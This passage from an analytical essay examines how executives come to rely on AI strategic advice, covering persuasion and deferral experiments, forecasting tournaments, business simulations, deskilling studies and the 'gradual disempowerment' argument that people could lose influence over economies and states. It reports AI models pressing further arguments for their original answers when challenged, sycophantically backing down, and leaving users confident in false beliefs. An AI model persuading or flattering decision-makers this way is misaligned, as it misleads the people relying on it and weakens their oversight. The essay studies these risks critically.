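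The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. For executives, more material also means more that nobody has time to check, as with the longer lists of risks that AI helps managers write. Persuasion helps when the advice is right, since it should then raise the correct-acceptance rate.

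Covert persuasion may be much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied 3,160 people. A chatbot secretly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved their opinions by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for one openly persuasive conversation.

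The experiment suggests that asking a system to argue for a deal could influence an executive more than a slight slant in its everyday answers. But the participants were members of the public who already had views on a policy. A director with no view of a software company's value has nothing to compare a slanted estimate with, and the experiment doesn't show how far that estimate would move her.

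The closest evidence on business decisions comes from *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (Randazzo and colleagues, 2025), a study of Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem. When consultants challenged the model's answers by checking facts, pointing out problems or disagreeing, it often responded with further arguments for its original answer, sometimes along with an apology or more data. Companies tell employees to challenge AI output in these ways, but doing so exposed the consultants to more persuasion. The study doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often this changed a final decision, and newer models may behave differently.

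A sycophantic model and one that defends its answers cause a similar problem. If the pump company's director questions the $400 million valuation, the system may back down because she sounds doubtful, or it may write four more paragraphs supporting the figure. She can't tell from either response whether the figure is right. Asking for the case against a recommendation can bring up objections, but to check the valuation she needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as the customer contracts.

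### Choosing the options and criteria

An advisor can also settle a decision before anyone weighs it by choosing which options to compare and how to judge them. If the pump company's managers ask an AI system how to grow, it could compare buying the competitor with building a new factory and score each from 1 to 10. The table adds the option of raising margins and two criteria that a question about growth might leave out.

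| Option | Sales growth | Speed | Return on capital | Ease of reversing | Average of growth and speed | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the competitor | 9 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 8.5 | 5.75 |
| Build a factory | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Raise margins | 2 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 6.25 |

If the system scores the options only on growth and speed, buying the competitor wins easily. On all four criteria, raising margins scores highest, but if the system leaves that option out, the acquisition still wins. Checking the scores in the report could expose a wrong sales forecast but not a missing option, so the directors could find no errors and still vote for a purchase they would have rejected if they had seen the whole table.

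This can happen even if the system is unbiased, because the managers' own question pointed it toward growth. AI can also help people find more options, as it did for the MBA students. The risk is greatest when the same system lists the options, sets the criteria and recommends a winner, because no step then gives anyone else a reason to reopen the question.

The MIT Solve experiment shows how a hidden choice of this kind can affect real decisions. GPT-4 gave each entry a percentage score on each criterion, and the researchers counted anything below 75% as a fail. They describe this threshold as "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it because the organizers wanted to screen out more than half of the entries. A lower threshold would have turned some of GPT-4's rejections into passes, and screeners would probably have passed more of those entries, even though the entries and the model were the same.

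The option to wait until more is known can also disappear. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions, chosen because the AI got them wrong, and could always decline to respond. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports that access to AI advice cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%. People's confidence nearly doubled. It made no difference whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested.

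These figures show that people who would otherwise have admitted ignorance accepted a wrong answer when the AI gave one. They don't show whether AI advice helps on balance, because the AI was always wrong. Rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones made people more willing to say they didn't know, but still far less willing than people without AI. Unlike the participants, executives can order more research before they decide, though a board that receives a finished recommendation may be less likely to ask for it.

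### Ceded judgment in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often people hand over their judgment in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million consumer conversations. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, used an AI classifier to identify conversations that could leave users with distorted beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values.

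The classifier found serious potential for distorted beliefs in about one in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgments in one in 2,100 and for distorted actions in one in 6,000. Milder cases were much more common. The rates were highest in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle. Users often contributed to the problem by asking the system what they should do and accepting the answer with little resistance. Some had it write personal messages and sent them unchanged.

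These rates would be a poor estimate for executives. Many consumer conversations, such as requests to fix code, involve no important judgment, so the rate must be higher among conversations about real decisions. On the other hand, executives usually ask less personal questions and have colleagues who may object. The researchers also saw only the conversations, so they usually couldn't tell what users did next.

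Users gave higher ratings to conversations that put their judgment at risk. Ratings were lower than usual when there were signs that users had acted on the system's value judgments or sent messages it had drafted, and some of these users expressed regret. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated those conversations highly. A company that chooses its AI advisor by asking executives which one they find most helpful could therefore end up with the one that most often leaves them confident in false beliefs.

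## How good AI strategic advice is, and when following it is right

A persuasive AI advisor does harm only when its advice is worse than what the executive would have decided without it. In one test scored against real outcomes, the best AI systems beat managers and investors by a wide margin, so an executive can also lose a lot by resisting good advice.

### The case for deferring

An executive who rejects a recommendation usually falls back on her own judgment, which has an error rate too. If the AI advisor is more accurate and her own view adds nothing to it, she should adopt its advice unchanged, according to the best-weight formula given earlier. She may feel that adjusting the advice is part of her job, but doing so would add error to the company's decisions. Chief executives already defer in this way to tax lawyers and actuaries, whose work they couldn't redo.

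Overruling a good advisor is also harder than it looks. If rejecting a recommendation means doing nothing, a person who reviews the advice improves on accepting all of it only when

share wrong × correct-rejection rate × loss avoided > share right × (1 − correct-acceptance rate) × gain missed

Suppose 95% of a system's recommendations are right, and following a wrong one does as much harm as following a right one does good. A director who rejects 5% of the right recommendations would have to reject more than 95% of the wrong ones to do better than accepting them all. None of the pilots, doctors or puzzle solvers described earlier came close to catching that share of errors.

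### A tournament on live ventures

The best evidence that AI can predict business outcomes better than people comes from a study of projects on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money in the fall of 2025. No model could have memorized the answers, because every project launched after the models' training data ended and the researchers posted the predictions publicly before anyone knew the results.

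The AI models and the people all worked from the same anonymous project summaries of about 500 words, written by GPT-5. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders and picked the one it expected to raise more money. The projects were then ranked by their number of wins. The researchers also recruited 346 managers, who compared three pairs each, and pooled their choices into a single ranking. Three investors with MBA training and experience in fields such as venture capital ranked all 30 projects on paper, while being filmed and without using any technology.

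The main measure of accuracy was the rank correlation between the predicted order and the actual one. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if the prediction is no better than chance, and −1 if the prediction is exactly backward. With *n* projects and no ties,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

The table shows two forecasts for five imaginary ventures.

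| Venture | Actual rank | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 3 |

In both forecasts the squared differences add up to 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. Both put eight of the ten possible pairs in the right order. But Forecast 1 ranks the best venture third, while Forecast 2 ranks the top two correctly and misorders only the weaker ones. An investor with money for one venture would much prefer Forecast 2.

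The results of the real tournament also depend on which kind of accuracy matters. The last column shows how much money a forecaster's five favorite projects raised, as a share of what the true top five raised.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best AI model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
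| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The managers' joint ranking was poor enough overall that it could be due to chance, but it identified the biggest successes better than any of the investors did. Funds raised ranged from $10 to $481,926, so a few projects mattered far more than the rest. The ranking is also weak evidence of how well a single manager would have done, because only two or three people judged each pairing.

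Gemini's lead over the best investor would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the two were equally good. Picking the best of about twenty models after the fact also makes the winner look better than it is. But the main GPT-5 models were close behind, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.71. In a second round with 26 other projects, the same models were again among the strongest, though their correlations were somewhat lower. Claude models ranked near the bottom of the AI group although they did well on most general tests, so a company can't assume that a model with a strong reputation will be good at the decisions it faces.

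### Whether people improve on a better advisor

When Csaszar and colleagues combined the ranking from Gemini, the best model, with the best investor's, the result was worse than Gemini's alone, with the correlation falling from 0.74 to 0.67. Combining Gemini's ranking with a small GPT-5 model's raised the correlation to 0.77, though that gain could be due to chance.

These combinations gave both rankings equal weight, which is too much for the weaker one, but better weights would hardly have helped. A combined score of 0.67 implies a correlation of about 0.58 between the investor's ranking and Gemini's. With that correlation, the best combination would give the investor's ranking about 4% of the weight and still score 0.74. The investor's ranking seems to have added almost no useful information to Gemini's.

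The same thing happens in other fields. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding AI helped when people were better than the AI, but adding people lowered performance when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and results were more favorable when people and AI created something, such as a text. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so few involved systems like today's.

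Average performance doesn't show the cases where a person knows something the system doesn't. In an experiment with 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants, GPT-4 raised the quality of work on many tasks by more than 40%. But on a business case that required combining noisy information about a particular firm, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right recommendation.

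In the Kickstarter case, people had little chance to use such knowledge, because everyone read the same summary and nobody could meet a founder. An executive considering an acquisition may know that the target's chief engineer is about to leave. If the system doesn't have that fact, she has a good reason to depart from its advice, though it would be better to give it the fact and ask again.

### Running a simulated company

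Picking winners is only part of strategy, so other researchers have tested whether AI can run a company through a long series of linked decisions. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) had 34 models play a business-school game in which the player manages a battery company for up to eight simulated years. The player divides a small research budget between an established technology, which brings in 80% of revenue, and an unproven one. Sales of the established technology drop around the fourth year, but the unproven one pays off only after several years of investment. The researchers changed all the names so that models wouldn't recognize the game and recall published advice on winning it.

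Each run's score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini, beat the average score of 249 MBA students playing for the first time. More advanced models from later in 2025, including GPT-5, scored below that average. They earned high profits but spent too little on the new technology, and the game often "fired" them early for missing sales forecasts or losing money. In a version without firing, they still neglected the new technology.

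Whether this was bad strategy depends partly on the scoring. The instructions didn't specify whether to maximize profit or growth, and GPT-5 would look much better if only profit counted. The students were also taking a course on how new technologies displace old ones, so they had reason to expect the twist.

Caution was also the most common fault in Dai, Peng and colleagues' *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026). Five models played a chief executive who moves capital between business units after hearing conflicting advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing. In 21 of 65 plans, the model moved too little money for the company's situation. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku moved too much. It followed the marketing chief's advice almost entirely and shifted 21% of the capital, which the company's finances and technology could not support.

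This is weak evidence about current AI. The five models were small or old, each tried the 13 scenarios once, and no people took the test for comparison. The researchers also wrote the rules for how bold a plan should be.

Two newer simulations tested stronger models. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave 16 models $1 million each to run a software startup for 500 simulated days. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, ended with $12.6 million. GPT-5.6 Sol reached $11.3 million in one run but went bankrupt in its other two. Only one other model finished any run with more than $1 million. A simple program that followed fixed rules and used no AI model ended with $15.8 million. The comparison favors the program, because the researchers tried many versions of its rules in the simulator and reported the best.

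In Yan, Huo and colleagues' *CEO Arena* (2026), eight AI-run companies competed in one market for 500 simulated days. GPT-6 Astra came first, with an average gain of about $117,000 on starting cash of $500,000, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with $98,000. Both beat a program with fixed rules, which lost $47,000 on average, but five of the eight AI models did worse than the program. Sol had lost to fixed rules in the earlier simulation, so a model's result depends heavily on how the simulated world is designed.

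Neither simulation included human players, so they don't show whether an executive would have done better. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), a simulated coffee supply chain in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned slightly more than GPT-6 Astra, also had no human players. The simulations do show that AI performance is uneven. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that AI agents were not yet reliable across a range of business tasks. An executive who asks for one recommendation sees only one attempt, and can't tell whether it is like the run that made $11.3 million or one of the two that went bankrupt.

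### What the tests leave out

In the Kickstarter tournament, people had already chosen the 30 projects and decided that success meant raising money. The tournament therefore didn't test choosing the options and criteria, which can settle a decision before anyone ranks anything. The outcome also depended only on the public's response, while the success of an acquisition depends partly on how well the buyer runs the merged firm.

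Simulations include more of these decisions, but their designers program the payoffs. The battery game always rewards early investment in the new technology if the player times it well, whereas a real company can invest patiently and find that customers never want the technology.

Skill at one kind of forecast may not carry over to another. Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Kickstarter winner, was among the models that put too much weight on recent returns when forecasting the American stock market. Most of their research used GPT-4o, whose forecasts of a stock's monthly return averaged 2.0%, while actual returns averaged 1.1%. They also asked it for ranges that should contain the actual return 80% of the time, but its ranges did so 69% of the time. Ranges taken directly from each stock's past returns contained the actual return 78% of the time.

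Telling the model to avoid human biases didn't solve the problem. The most effective fix was to have GPT-4o study research on how investors extrapolate and then rewrite its own instructions, but this removed only about 30% of the excess weight it put on recent returns. Newer models may do better. Executives have reason to compare a system's sales forecast with a simple benchmark, such as how often similar forecasts came true in the past.

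Unlike Kickstarter projects, which can't respond to a forecast, rivals respond to a company's strategy. *CEO Arena* measured this effect by replacing the fixed-rule program running one company with an AI model and letting all the competitors adapt. Putting Sol in charge raised the company's result by about $132,000 on average but reduced its seven rivals' combined result by $221,000. Putting Astra in charge raised the company's result by $116,000 and its rivals' combined result by $350,000, possibly because the rivals cut their spending. These averages come from only three versions of the market, but they show why a forecast that treats competitors as fixed can be wrong about the effect of a company's own move.

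Accurate advice may also bring no advantage if competitors have it too. If every bidder for the pump company's target has the same accurate valuation, the winner will probably pay close to what the target is worth.

### Whether AI can produce a new strategy

Teppo Felin, a strategy scholar at the University of Utah, thinks AI has a more basic problem than missing tests. In the published debate *Can AI Do Strategy?*, he argues that AI finds patterns in past data, while strategy depends on a theory about the future. In his view, a company creates unusual value by believing something that others reject and working out how to make it true.

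His example is a language model trained on every scientific text available in 1633, when Galileo was defending the claim that the Earth moves around the Sun. Most of those texts contradicted that claim, so the model's output would have too. A model trained on past business plans might likewise rate the most original plan poorly because it least resembles earlier successes.

Felipe Csaszar, who also led the Kickstarter research, replies that people, too, learn only from past experience. In his view, AI doesn't need to think like a strategist, just as an airplane doesn't need to flap its wings. AI could generate and test millions of business models, including combinations that nobody has tried, or one AI system could propose a plan while others criticize it and simulate competitors' reactions. He would judge AI by its measured performance, so he wants researchers to build tests that let AI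 systems learn which strategies work.

Felin's example shows that a model can reproduce the consensus of its time, but most astronomers of 1633 would have done the same. AI should be compared with the executives who would otherwise decide, and few of them can see past a mistaken consensus as Galileo did. AI has also designed proteins and generated new scientific hypotheses, so training on past data doesn't rule out new ideas.

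However, Csaszar concedes that strategy does not yet have a test comparable to testing a protein in a laboratory. Evidence from Kickstarter supports his view of AI's ability to evaluate proposals whose results arrive within weeks, but it doesn't show whether AI could recognize a plan that will look foolish for five years and then succeed. He recommends keeping human oversight where the stakes are high and feedback is weak, which is true of most acquisitions.

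### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

Even an advisor that is right more often than the executive may serve the wrong aim. GPT-5 was good at making money in the battery game, but it left the company with little future once the old technology declined. Stating the aim more clearly is not always enough. When Allen and McDonald added instructions to focus on the new technology, GPT-5 improved slightly, but o3-mini, the best performer under the original instructions, invested so heavily that it lost money and got fired earlier. The pump company's owners might care about both profit and keeping a factory open, and a record of accurate profit forecasts doesn't show how a system would trade one off against the other.

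An accurate advisor can still lose money overall if its rare errors are costly enough. Suppose an AI advisor is right 95% of the time. Each right recommendation earns the company $1 million, and each wrong one costs it $30 million. Without the AI, the directors are right only 80% of the time, but they avoid the largest risks, so their errors cost $2 million each.

| Over 100 decisions | Right | Gains | Wrong | Losses | Total |
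|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advisor | 95 | $95 million | 5 | $150 million | −$55 million |
| Directors | 80 | $80 million | 20 | $40 million | +$40 million |

With errors this costly, the advisor would have to be right almost 97% of the time for the company to break even. The company might not discover the problem for years. There is a 36% chance that the first twenty recommendations are all right, which would earn $20 million and make deferring look like an excellent policy.

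The example depends on the directors avoiding the $30 million errors. If their own errors were just as expensive, they would lose $520 million over 100 decisions, and the company should prefer the AI advisor. An executive therefore needs to know how costly the advisor's errors are compared with her own, and whether they both make errors in the same cases.

Reviewing the advice is also more worthwhile when errors are costly. If errors cost no more than successes gain, a director who wrongly rejects 5% of the right recommendations must catch more than 95% of the wrong ones for her review to be worthwhile. She needs to catch only a little over 3% if errors cost thirty times as much. An executive can therefore reasonably follow a proven system on frequent decisions with limited losses, and still insist on an independent review before a $400 million purchase.

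The calculation also covers only one company. A mistake that one company could survive alone would do far more damage if all its competitors followed the same model and made the same mistake at once.

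## How individual reliance becomes an organization's dependence

A director who follows an AI advisor on one purchase can still reject its advice on the next. A company depends on the advisor once rejecting its advice is no longer a real option, either because nobody on the staff could do the analysis without it or because competitors would move first. Researchers have studied parts of this change, but mostly outside boardrooms. The table lists the steps in order. "Measured" means someone has observed the step in at least one setting, "inferred" means it follows from measurements or incentives elsewhere, and "conjectured" means it is supported by reasoning but hasn't been tested.

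| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Doubts and conditions drop out of an analysis on its way to the board | Conjectured |
| People lose the skill to work unaided, or never learn it | Measured in doctors, with conflicting results; inferred for strategists |
| Competition makes it costly to review advice | Inferred |
| Companies that share an advisor make similar decisions | Measured in short-story writing; inferred for strategy |
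| People lose influence over the economy and the state | Conjectured |

### Conditions that never reach the board

The first step is the loss of caveats, which Hill calls qualification attrition. In Hill's example, an analysis finds with moderate confidence that Option A is best if demand stays above a certain level and a particular supplier remains available. After a few rounds of summarizing, the finding can become simply that the analysis identifies Option A as optimal.

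Here is how it might happen at the pump company, where an analyst has valued the acquisition target.

| Document | What it says about the price | What a reader can no longer tell |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's note | Worth $400 million if the two largest customers renew, $280 million if they leave. The chance of renewal is about 70%. | |
| AI summary | Worth $400 million, assuming that key customers renew. | How likely renewal is, and what the target is worth without it |
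| Managers' briefing | Worth $400 million. Risks include customer concentration. | That the valuation depends on renewal |
| Board paper | Analysis supports a price of $400 million. | That there was any condition |

Each writer could defend their document as a fair summary of the previous one. But on the analyst's figures, the target is worth $364 million on average (0.7 × 400 + 0.3 × 280), so a board that pays $400 million overpays by $36 million. A director who sees only the board paper can't work this out.

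Small losses at each stage add up. If each of the three rewrites dropped 20% of the remaining conditions, only about half of the analyst's original conditions would reach the board.

Hill is concerned with the gap between what people need to know to approve a decision soundly and what they can see, understand and question. A board far from the original analysis can still have a small gap if it gets reliable summaries and independent checks and can order more work. The length of a paper matters less than this gap, since a sixty-page paper can bury a crucial condition that a one-page paper keeps.

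Hill's theory is untested. Hill suggests testing it by tracing successive drafts of real recommendations, and by running experiments that hold the analysis constant and either keep or remove the caveats. The theory would add little if the gap did not predict badly founded decisions after researchers accounted for the quality of the analysis. AI could also reduce the problem, because a director with access to the analyst's note could ask a system to list every condition in it.

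### The colonoscopy studies

A board that receives a bare figure can still have its staff check it, if someone on the staff knows how. The best-known evidence that AI can erode such skills comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. In a 2025 study of four Polish centers that introduced this software, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without it in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

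The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, though the data are consistent with a true drop of between 1.6 and 10.5 points.

The study was observational, so something other than the software may have caused the drop. The patients differed between the two periods, and Zhou points out that it isn't clear how all of the later patients came to be examined without AI. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. But the later group had more men, who were more likely to have adenomas, and that should have raised the detection rate. Still, doctors found about as many advanced adenomas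 and cancers as before.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and found only this study. A newer trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

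| Doctors | Before using AI | While using AI | After giving it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers detected no change in either group's unaided performance. They suggest the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when their unaided work was measured, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If so, the loss of skill may be temporary.

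The Norwegian result does not rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with anything from a drop of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so the trial could have missed a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors also gained practice during the many months between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some deskilling.

### What this can imply for strategists

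Together the studies show that deskilling can happen within months, even among people with decades of experience, and that it may be temporary. They can't show how large the effect would be for strategists. Colonoscopy is a visual task that doctors repeat many times a week, and they can recover their skill by doing it unaided for a while. An executive who wants to practice evaluating acquisitions may have to wait years for the next one, although someone who makes one such decision a decade may have little practiced skill to lose.

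The loss of unaided skill may not matter if the machine is always available and reliable. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. But Budzyń and colleagues ask whether part of that difference arose because using AI had made the doctors worse at working without it. Even when AI is available, an executive needs to know enough about valuation to notice when the AI's valuation is wrong.

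The effect on juniors is even less certain. All the Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, so the trial doesn't show what happens to people who learn the work with AI from the start. But the less experienced doctors found more polyps while the software was marking them and kept no detectable gain when it was gone, which hints that working beside a good system doesn't necessarily teach people to do what it does.

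A company can lose a skill even if none of its employees do. Suppose eight people at the pump company can value a target by hand. The company stops training new ones because software now drafts the valuations, and two of the eight leave each year. After four years nobody at the company can do it, although all eight kept the skill until they left. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a related process called "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over and so need the AI sooner. The process is plausible, but the paper infers it from incentives and does not measure it. A company could check for it by counting how many of its people have recently done the work unaided.

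### Competition and the cost of review

Even a company with skilled reviewers may feel it can't wait for them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that keep strict human oversight will fall behind those that give AI substantial control, and may eventually be unable to compete.

The $200,000 review described earlier catches half of all $100 million errors, so it is worth its price if the chance of such an error is above 0.4%. But if the review takes three weeks, a rival might buy the target in that time. If the chance of that is 10% and the purchase has an expected value of $20 million to the company, the delay costs another $2 million on average. The review is then worthwhile only if the chance of a $100 million error is above 4.4%.

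Companies are more tempted to skip reviews because they know at once when they lose a deal but may not find out for four years that they bought the wrong business. Until then, a company that skips reviews looks faster and better run, and investors in its rivals may ask why those companies are so slow.

The idea that competition pushes companies to drop human review is an inference from incentives, and it is stronger for some decisions than for others. If one company's software reprices spare parts every hour, a competitor that needs a manager to approve each change will be at a disadvantage. An acquisition usually takes months to negotiate, so a board can have it reviewed in the meantime. Companies that make bad decisions also eventually lose ground to competitors, which gives them some reason to keep checking.

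Companies that make AI already describe this pressure. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they can't safely slow the race on their own, and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint.

Anthropic, one of these companies, has also published figures on how much of its code Claude writes. The share was 80% according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and over 90% in September 2026 according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

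An AI company is an unusual employer, and programmers can test code much faster than executives can test a strategy. But Claude has also improved at choices that take judgment. The Next Web describes an internal test in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

People can hand over most of the work and still decide what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 coding sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry them out. *Can AI Do Strategy?* proposes a similar division for strategy, in which people frame the problem and authorize the commitment even when AI does much of the analysis. That division is harder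 to maintain when whoever does the analysis also determines which options look reasonable.

### When competitors share an advisor

Competitors that buy advice from the same few AI companies may also start to make the same decisions. This follows partly from arithmetic. Suppose ten companies have different first estimates of what a business is worth, receive the same AI valuation and give it the same weight of advice, *w*. Each final estimate is (1 − *w*) times the company's own estimate plus *w* times the shared one. The shared part is identical for all ten, so

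spread of final estimates = (1 − *w*) × spread of first estimates

If each company gives the advice a weight of 0.39, the average in the advice experiments, the ten estimates end up 39% closer together. If every company adopts the advice outright, the estimates become identical.

The available evidence of such convergence comes from writing. Hill cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which AI help improved individual short stories but made them less varied as a group. Hill warns that the experiment illustrates a possible mechanism and doesn't show that strategy meetings lose dissent. Business plans may vary less than stories to begin with, because costs and customers constrain them.

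Companies may not converge completely, because they can give AI systems private information and different aims, and because different systems give different answers. In the Kickstarter tournament, models from different suppliers ranked the same 30 projects with very different accuracy, so they cannot all have produced the same ranking. In the South Korean pension experiment, one AI model recommended an aggressive portfolio and another a cautious one.

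When companies share an advisor, they are more likely to make the same errors at the same time, even if errors don't become more common. Suppose ten pump makers each have a 5% chance of making a serious mistake about which technology to invest in. If they decide independently, the chance that at least half of them get it wrong is about one in 16,000. If all ten follow one system with the same 5% error rate, the chance that all of them get it wrong is one in 20. Each company's own risk is 5% in both cases, but customers, lenders and workers face a much greater risk that a whole industry fails at once.

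A shared mistake is also harder to discover. The success of a rival that chose differently can reveal a company's error long before the company's own results do, but there is no such rival if every company made the same choice.

Asking a second AI system may not reveal the mistake because, as Hill notes, it may rely on the same premise or data as the first. The two systems may also agree because the evidence is sound, so an executive needs to know where each answer came from.

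### From companies to society

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from companies to societies. They use "gradual disempowerment" to mean that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has six premises.

1. The economy, governments and other large systems broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
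2. People keep these systems on course in two ways. They act deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because the systems need human work and thought. A government, for instance, needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
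4. These systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so problems spread. A company can use its wealth to influence laws, for example, and then use the laws to become wealthier.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people could become unable to command resources or influence what happens. Kulveit and colleagues think this could be permanent and could even lead to human extinction.

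The first two premises describe the present and are fairly easy to support. Labor has received around 60% of American national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, so people matter as workers and as buyers. The best evidence for the third is an analogy with governments that live on oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxing their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this makes them less responsive to those citizens. The fourth and fifth have precedents such as the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes.

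The sixth premise is conjecture. It requires that AI replace people in nearly every role that gives them influence, and that attempts to reverse this fail. Someone could accept the first five premises and still expect people to have enough influence to correct serious mistakes, though less than they have now.

The argument applies even if every AI system follows its instructions. Every company in an industry could have an AI advisor that faithfully pursues long-term profit, and every board could accept its advice. If the most profitable course is to employ almost nobody and to lobby against the taxes that would support those who lost their jobs, an advisor that recommends it has done what its board asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think making AI systems follow their designers' intentions is not enough.

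### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice this process, it weakens their means of stopping it. People might ask the government to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from replacing them would have more money to spend on influencing it.

Institutions can keep one another in check, but the links between them can also do harm, and fixing a problem in one place may move it to another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer depend on employers, but they depend far more on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

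In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. His main complaint is that they include feedback that makes disempowerment worse but none that slows it. In their account, society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas history is full of conflict, organized resistance and sudden reversals. Jedlička also borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

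Kulveit and colleagues cite research arguing that economic and military competition can constrain overall outcomes even when everyone is free, for a while, to make less competitive choices. A company may refuse to hand its decisions to AI but go bankrupt, leaving only companies that handed theirs over. Resistance could fail this way, but it won't necessarily. Laws can apply to all competitors at once, so that none of them gains by handing over decisions first.

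There are signs of the resistance Jedlička expects. In a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey, 57% of Americans opposed building a data center in their community (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). But public opposition works best against things people can see, such as a building, and a board's growing habit of approving whatever its AI advisor recommends develops in private.

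In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even if AI's capabilities improve quickly, the speed at which people, organizations and institutions change will limit how fast it transforms the economy. They expect the transformation to take decades and want policy to focus on making society more resilient.

The central bank surveys fit this view, since executives averaged only 1.5 hours of AI use a week at the start of 2026. Anthropic's figures are evidence against it, at least for one company that is unusually keen to use its own product. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, boards have more time to notice what they are handing over. But slow change can still end in dependence, and people may be less likely to object because each year looks much like the last.

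Better measurements would help determine how fast this is happening. The surveys of executives don't measure two of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose: the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision.

### The dispute among AI company leaders

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any person. During the debate, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. They said some Anthropic employees believe that humanity will hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should, as long as it can do so safely.

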